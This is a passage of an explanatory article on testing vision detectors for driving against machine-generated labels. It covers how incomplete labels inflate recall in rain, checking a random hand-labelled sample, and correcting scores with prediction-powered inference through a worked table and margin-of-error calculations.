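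The treatment of small objects could also affect the scores. Gohari and colleagues removed objects below 20×20 pixels from the ground truth before scoring. Unless they also ignored detections on these objects, a detector that found a distant car received a false positive for it.

### The case for machine labels

The strongest argument for machine labels is scale. If Gohari and colleagues' 156,345 images average as many objects as the 750 they labelled by hand, they contain about 660,000 objects. Penquitt and colleagues' annotators took an average of 7.3 seconds to draw or check a box in KITTI and 11.6 seconds in Cityscapes. At those speeds, drawing or checking one box per object would take between 1,350 and 2,130 hours, not counting the time to find the objects. The 750 test images would take about 6 to 10 hours.

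A labelling model can also be much better than the detector in a car. It can be larger, because it doesn't have to run in real time, and it can use frames from later in the drive. A sign that is 10 pixels wide at 100 metres is 50 pixels wide at 20 metres. If the model recognises the sign at 20 metres and a tracker carries the label back to the frame taken at 100 metres, that earlier frame gets a box that the model could not have drawn from it alone.

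Labels from another sensor can reduce the bias even when they are incomplete. Lidar doesn't depend on daylight, so the objects it misses at night should correlate less with those a camera-based detector misses. The tested detector's recall is then more similar on labelled and unlabelled objects, which reduces the error in measured recall. However, heavy rain interferes with both sensors, and lidar alone can't read the number on a speed limit sign.

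These advantages matter most for training sets and for finding interesting scenes in large amounts of footage. For a test set, the tester also has to know how complete the labels are in each condition.

### Checking a sample and correcting the score

The best check is to have people label a random sample of images from each condition without seeing the machine labels. If they find 100 signs in the sampled rain images and the labelling detector had boxed 62 of them, its recall is 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 71%, assuming the signs are independent. If it had boxed 78 of 100 in clear weather, the interval would be about 69% to 85%. Reporting both recall figures would show readers that the rain labels are less complete.

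The sample has to be random. If the tester picks only images in which the labelling detector found something, nobody checks the images in which it missed every object.

Blind annotation is slower. In Penquitt and colleagues' experiment, choosing a class without a proposal took about twice as long as answering with one. Using blind annotation only for the sample limits the extra time, and people can check the remaining images with the machine labels in view.

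For signs and other fixed objects, labels can come from clear-weather images of the same place, such as those in ACDC. In the worked example, using machine labels from the clear images lowers measured rain recall from 83% to 76%, which removes about a third of the overestimate. The rest comes from signs that the labelling detector misses even in clear weather, and having people label the clear images would remove most of it. Clear-image labels don't work for cars and pedestrians, which move between images, unless software added the rain to the same image.

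A hand-labelled sample can also correct the score for the whole test set. The tester scores the detector on all images against the machine labels, then adds the difference between the human and machine results on the sample:

corrected score = machine score on all images + (human score on the sample − machine score on the sample)

This is the basic form of a method called prediction-powered inference. For the worked example, the results might look like this:

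| Condition | Machine labels, all images | Machine labels, sample | Human labels, sample | Corrected recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 91% | 83% | 82% |
| Rain | 83% | 85% | 65% | 63% |

The corrected drop is 19 points, compared with 7 points from machine labels alone. Each condition needs its own correction, because applying the 8-point correction from clear weather to the rain images would give a recall of 75%, still 12 points too high.

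The tester could use the human score on the sample and ignore the machine labels. Whether the combined method is more precise depends on how closely the human and machine labels agree from image to image. Suppose people label 250 of 5,000 rain images, and the score is the average recall per image. If recall against human labels has a standard deviation of 30 points between images, the sample alone has a 95% margin of error of about ±3.7 points.

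If the human-minus-machine difference has a standard deviation of only 20 points, and recall against machine labels has one of 25, the combined margin is:

1.96 × √(20²/250 + 25²/5,000) ≈ 2.6 points

That is about as precise as labelling 520 images by hand. But if the difference has a standard deviation of 35 points, the margin grows to 4.4 points, and the tester would do better to ignore the machine labels. A spread that large is more likely in the hardest conditions, where machine labels are least reliable.

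These margins assume independent images, so with video the tester should sample and resample whole drives rather than individual frames. The correction also can't recover signs that the human annotators missed.
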